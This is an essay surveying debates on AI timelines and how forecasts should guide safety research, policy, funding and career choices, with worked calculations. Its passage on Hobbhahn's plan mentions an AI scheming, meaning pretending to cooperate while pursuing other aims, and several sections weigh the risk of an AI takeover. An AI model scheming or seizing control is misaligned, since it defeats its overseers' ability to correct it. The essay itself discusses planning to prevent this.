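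Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters a great deal, and called it the main reason that timeline research is useful. But he considered it a separate question, arguing that the date depends on which architecture succeeds first, so researchers should study architectures directly. Adam Jermyn replied that the date can also affect which architecture succeeds. For example, if humanity lost the ability to make chips, progress would slow, and researchers would have time to discover designs that nobody can build today. Wentworth said he would probably accept a narrower version of this claim, that the time the current architecture needs to reach AGI helps determine whether another overtakes it.

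Someone choosing a research project can use the date as evidence about the architecture without settling which causes the other, as long as the two are correlated and nobody has a better way to predict the architecture. But Wentworth is right that two people with the same median date may expect very different systems, and if so they should choose different projects. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* makes a similar distinction. If AI improves itself rapidly before it has changed much else, AGI will arrive in a world like ours, and preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. If an AI-driven economic boom comes first, governments may already be struggling to keep up by the time anyone can build AGI.

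### Plans that survive new forecasts

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, went further in 2025. She wants an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She argued that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and find something worse.

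In her view, such people wrongly treat the median date as a deadline. AI is as likely to arrive after that date as before it. Suppose a project does 2 units of good in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 5 in 2029. Its owner drops it at the start of 2027, searches for six months and finds a replacement that does 3 units a year. If AI arrives at the start of 2029, the original project would have done 5 units of good and the replacement 4.5. If AI arrives a year later, the totals are 10 and 7.5. The argument works because this project does good each year. The funder's slow project described earlier was worth nothing until it was finished, so a new forecast could justify switching in that case.

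Elmore's plan still depends on a rough forecast. A pause that began many decades before anyone could build a dangerous system would give up a lot of benefits for little extra safety. She answers that people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close. Like Karnofsky, she thinks the forecast already settles the decision, so later updates don't change it. Someone who doubts that the danger is close would still need a forecast before agreeing with her. One reader agreed that people fixate too much on a median year, but replied that forecasts had also helped persuade governments and others who did not yet expect powerful AI soon.

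### The next three years

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2025 that a median timeline of 15 years rather than 6 makes little difference to what people should do. But he thought strategy should change substantially if the chance of full automation of AI R&D within three years rose from 20% to 50%. He advised against putting much effort into most disagreements about timelines, except when AI seems to have a large chance of arriving very soon, such as more than 25% within two years. He thought the speed of takeoff was much more important to debate.

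His two comparisons are hard to separate because a shorter median usually means a higher chance of early arrival. If the chance were the same every year, a 15-year median would imply a 13% chance within three years, and a 6-year median would imply 29%. By Shulman's reasoning, the shorter median would more than double the amount worth spending on a plan that helps only if AI arrives within those three years. Greenblatt's advice therefore works best for people whose choices don't depend much on whether AI arrives in the next few years, or who know the near-term chance separately from the median.

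Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement over an intelligence explosion before 2029 is about as wide as the gap he said would matter, so they have good reason to differ on how much to spend now on preparing for one.

Greenblatt also thought that policy work depends on whether very powerful AI arrives under the current US administration, whose term ends in January 2029. If it arrives before then, most of the officials who will have to deal with it are already in office, and advocates should concentrate on them. If it arrives later, advocates have more reason to build support in both parties and to prepare proposals for whoever wins. Zach Stein-Perlman, another of Wentworth's readers, believed that people in policy do use timelines to set priorities, and worried that readers would mistake an argument about alignment research for an argument about everything.

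### Sorting the decisions

Safety standards depend least on the date. A company that tests its models properly and prevents misuse protects people now and gains practice for handling more dangerous models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky favoured measures cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily, partly because regulators could then start from higher standards if political support grew later. The date does affect how soon a company needs its most expensive protections, such as security against theft by a foreign state.

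The case for basic research also doesn't depend much on the date, provided the research produces useful results along the way and would apply to more than one kind of AI. A general account of how neural networks store information is more likely to meet both conditions than a tool built around one design. But a researcher who thinks AI may arrive within 18 months has a stronger reason to test and deploy what already exists.

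Decisions about legislation depend partly on the date. Brundage cited the technology scholar David Collingridge, who described a dilemma in which governments act either too early, when they know little, or too late, when change is difficult. Collingridge's solution was to start with rules that can be reversed and keep revising them, which makes sense on almost any timeline. But a law that takes three years to pass and enforce is little help if AI arrives in two. Karnofsky observed that animal welfare campaigners had found it far easier to get pledges from companies than to change the law. If AI companies respond the same way, short timelines favour putting pressure on them first, even though Karnofsky thinks the risk can't become low without government policy.

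Whether to make a large purchase depends on the date because the value of the purchase depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive early. Someone who buys up chips ten years too early gives suppliers time to replace them, while a buyer who waits too long may find that rivals have already bought what matters.

A PhD is sensitive because most of its benefit comes at the end. Suppose someone could start useful safety work now, or spend five years on a PhD that would double what they achieve each year afterwards. If only work done before AI arrives counts, and AI arrives in *T* years, then:

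*Value of starting now = T*

*Value of the PhD = 2 × (T − 5), or nothing if T is less than 5*

The two are equal when *T* is 10, so a student who knew the date should choose the PhD only if AI were more than ten years away. For a student who doesn't know the date, the PhD can be the better choice even with a shorter median, because it gains most if AI comes late. If AI had the same chance of arriving every year, and leaving retirement aside, the PhD would be better whenever the chance of having at least five years was above 50%. Ord puts that chance at about 80%, so the PhD is better under his forecast, while starting work now is better under the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues.

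## Planning for early and late arrival at once

A student has to choose between a job and a PhD, but a foundation or a government can fund several projects that would produce results at different times. Ord's *Broad Timelines* is mostly advice for such funders. He tells them to plan for every date that is credible given the evidence, rather than adopt either short or long timelines.

His main reason is that capable, well-informed people still disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume many of them are wrong. Some people's forecasts even depend on who they last talked to. One participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits expecting superintelligence decades from now after talking with certain people, but not after talking with Kokotajlo.

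### Hedging and slow projects

Ord describes two mistakes that policymakers often make. The first is to hear that AI might arrive in two years or in thirty and adopt the more convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the experts to agree. Like Yudkowsky, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events begin, when only crude responses will be possible.

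He recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more of this. People who already work on AI risk may be doing so much of it that they are betting on early arrival rather than hedging, though he admits he can't see everything they do. One reader of the essay doubted that they hedge well, having found almost no research on problems other than alignment that explained how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

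Late arrival needs its own preparations because the world will have changed by then. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president and leading AI companies as now. By 2035, a burst bubble could have wiped out those companies, China could have overtaken the West in chips or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment could have made AI a bitter political issue. Ord therefore puts less weight on plans that depend on the people now in charge, and is less willing to compromise his values to please them. He also avoids claims that would discredit him if AI came late.

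He thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect, including the publisher's schedule and a year or more for its ideas to spread. But he thinks there is only about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

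Ord has seen slow projects succeed. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. But he took those risks in years when AGI didn't arrive, so these examples are weak evidence about whether the same risk is worth taking in December 2026. The 80% also depends on his forecast. Under the November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, a new book would keep less than 65% of its value.

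### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should still focus on short timelines. His forecast was also broad, with a 25% chance of full automation of AI R&D within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He and Ord mainly disagree about where effort does the most good.

Greenblatt thinks planning does more good if AI arrives soon. Fewer people are working on the problem now than would be later, and a plan can be more specific when less of the world has had time to change. He also considers early arrival more dangerous, and thinks most efforts achieve more when the danger is greater. People may also reason better about events that feel close.

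He adds that work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. A team that learns to test models in 2027 will have useful experience in 2035, but a team that plans to publish its first results in 2035 can't help in 2027. This advantage shrinks if later AI has a different architecture, as Paleka warned it might. Greenblatt takes especially seriously the objection that much of the work should aim at making the future better, not just avoiding disaster, and that such work may do more good on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

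### Plans written for early arrival

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research worried that almost nobody had published a detailed plan for AGI arriving within a few years. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice, but wouldn't accept a delay of more than three months. He thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by then. He assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment, sign a major treaty or agree to stop racing.

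Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must keep its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) safe from theft, because a thief could run the model without any of the company's protections. And the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not succeed in scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims). If the company met both goals, it could use that AI to do a century of human researchers' safety work in under a year, then apply the results to the next model.

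He compared the plan to adding brakes to a car without considering seatbelts or airbags. He also noticed that it was inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait longer than three months might also refuse to pay for his safety measures. One reader pointed out that planners who assume governments won't act in time leave out any work that might persuade governments to act.

Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* assumed a 2027 median. A week after METR's report, Jurkovic (2026) followed it with *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, which puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. Jurkovic's minimum goal is now a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic wants people without technical skills to press AI companies and California's government for this, and to lobby Washington if a major AI incident occurs.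 Most technical people outside the companies would measure AI progress and collect evidence of danger, while some researchers continued to work on alignment. This plan would give up most of the slower work that Ord wants to protect. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are on projects unlikely to produce results within a year, and that they should probably switch.

Hobbhahn took the arrival date as given, but Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project want to move it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* explains that the project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a wish list rather than another prediction. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the United States and China that bans runaway intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. On 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must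 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposed that the United States pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

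Amodei favours milder measures, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That might help one of Jurkovic's campaigns, but it would be too short to matter for a book that takes five years to write. A deal that lasted until 2040 would leave plenty of time for the book, so if the campaigns for a long pause succeed, much of the slow work that people set aside for them will become worth doing again.

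Mowshowitz rejects plans that would be too slow if the crucial events happen in 2027, and plans that have no fallback if they don't. Few individuals can prepare for both cases, but a field can if people who already work at AI companies or in key government jobs prepare for next year while students prepare for the 2030s. They can divide the work this way even if they all hold the same forecast.

### Leverage and the master's degree

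How many people should prepare for each possible AI arrival date depends partly on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then. *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, Multiplier, applies this idea to the choice between taking an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, but make no difference after that.

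A person who treats a median date as a deadline may conclude that starting work now and getting the degree first are equally good. If AI is due at the end of 2033, starting now gives seven years of work. Getting the degree first leaves five years at 1.4 times the effect, equivalent to seven years without the degree.

The author rejects the idea of a deadline because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it reaches any given level. The author therefore asks when the most important decisions will happen, and uses Greenblatt's rough estimates of how much of the importance falls in each period. This importance is spread later than Greenblatt's forecasts for AI itself. He puts only 15% of it before 2029, although he gives full automation of AI R&D a 25% chance by September 2028.

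| Period | Share of decision importance | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

On importance alone, the degree scores slightly higher. Starting now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The degree scores nothing before 2029 and then 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. The years after 2036 are worth the same either way, so neither total includes them.

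The author then triples the weight of the years before 2029, cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third, and rescales the shares to add up to 100, which gives the right-hand column. With these weights, starting now scores 87 and the degree about 61, so the author considers it better to start at once, even if less well equipped.

The multiplier doesn't need to be anywhere near three for this to happen. The post gives no break-even point, but simple arithmetic on the unadjusted shares supplies one. If *m* is the multiplier for the years before 2029, then:

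*Value of starting now = 15m + 45*

*Value of the degree = 63*

The two are equal when *m* is 1.2. Anyone who thinks that work in the next two years has at least a quarter more leverage than later work would do better to skip this degree.

The threefold figure is poorly supported. The author adapted it from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says it may be totally wrong. The true multiplier could be half as large without changing the result, but if early work had no extra leverage, the degree would be the better choice. The example also counts each year's work only towards decisions made in the same period. Work done in 2027 may influence a decision in 2031, which would further weaken the case for the degree.

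### Where the leverage lies

MacAskill and Mia Taylor doubt that early dates have the most leverage for every kind of work. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), they compare full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. They point out that preventing an AI takeover achieves more if the future it saves would be a good one:

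*Value of work against takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover*

To compare those futures, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of meeting four conditions. No group of fewer than 20 people can end up with nearly all the world's resources. Humanity must avoid other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. Enough of the people with power must have good values, and they must reflect on those values and put them into practice. Taylor's estimates multiply to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, which makes the 2035 future worth 29% more. MacAskill's multiply to 0.044 and 0.068, a difference of 54%. MacAskill is far more pessimistic about values, but both rank 2035 first.

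They rank 2027 lower mainly because a fast takeoff would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They rank 2045 lower mainly because China is more likely to be ahead by then, which they think would make extreme concentration of power more likely. Taylor's printed result for 2045 is 0.14, but the factors shown (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to about 0.157. Correcting this would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to roughly 75% and leave the ranking unchanged.

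Suppose someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI came in 2035. On these estimates, they have more leverage over the 2027 case if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI came that year. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. They are less convinced that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, funders could build up organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and are still under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

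The calculation differs for work that would improve the future without reducing the risk of an AI takeover, such as making it harder for a small group to use AI in a coup. That work is wasted if AI takes over, so it has more leverage on longer timelines, when the authors expect a takeover to be less likely. They tentatively advise people who do it to focus on dates such as 2045, though they can't tell whether the improvements would be easier or harder to make by then. This argument is close to the objection that Greenblatt took seriously.

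The authors describe many of their inputs as guesses. They had expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, but became unsure after thinking through China's growing influence. With a slightly different model, or on another day, they could easily have ranked 2027 first. They are more confident that planners should consider the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

A planner still has to multiply leverage by the probability of each date, and differences in probability can easily outweigh differences of 29% or 54%. A funder might think arrival around 2027 is three times as likely as arrival around 2035. Even with MacAskill's 54%, that funder should concentrate on 2027 unless the same money would reduce takeover risk about twice as much in 2035 (3 ÷ 1.54).

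### Whether work for late arrival can wait

A simple argument supports preparing for early arrival first, whatever the probabilities. People have to do that work now for it to help, and if AI comes late they will still have time for the rest. It is also easier to recover from wrongly expecting AI early, since someone who prepared for 2027 can draw up a new plan in 2028, while someone who prepared for 2040 can't go back.

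This works for tasks that more people or more money could speed up later, but not when each step depends on the one before. For example, a project might need three years to train researchers, three more for them to establish a field and another two for governments to adopt their findings. If it starts in January 2027, it finishes at the end of 2034. If it starts two years later, it finishes at the end of 2036, which is too late if AI arrives in 2035. A bigger budget could pay to train more researchers at once but would do little to shorten the training.

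Forethought's note gives several real examples. A politician can use a state office to reach a more powerful one. A community of AI safety researchers in China would probably take a long time to build, and would matter most if AI came late. Growth also compounds. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, a movement that starts two years late will be 17–36% smaller at any later date than if it had started on time.

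AI that can do research may shorten some of these sequences by doing decades of human work in months. Some people see this as a reason to start long research programmes even if AI is close, because a half-finished programme would give people something to direct the AI towards. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. AI can't speed up how officials and institutions gain experience or trust in the same way, so anyone who wants them to be ready by 2035 has to start preparing them before knowing whether AI will arrive in 2027.
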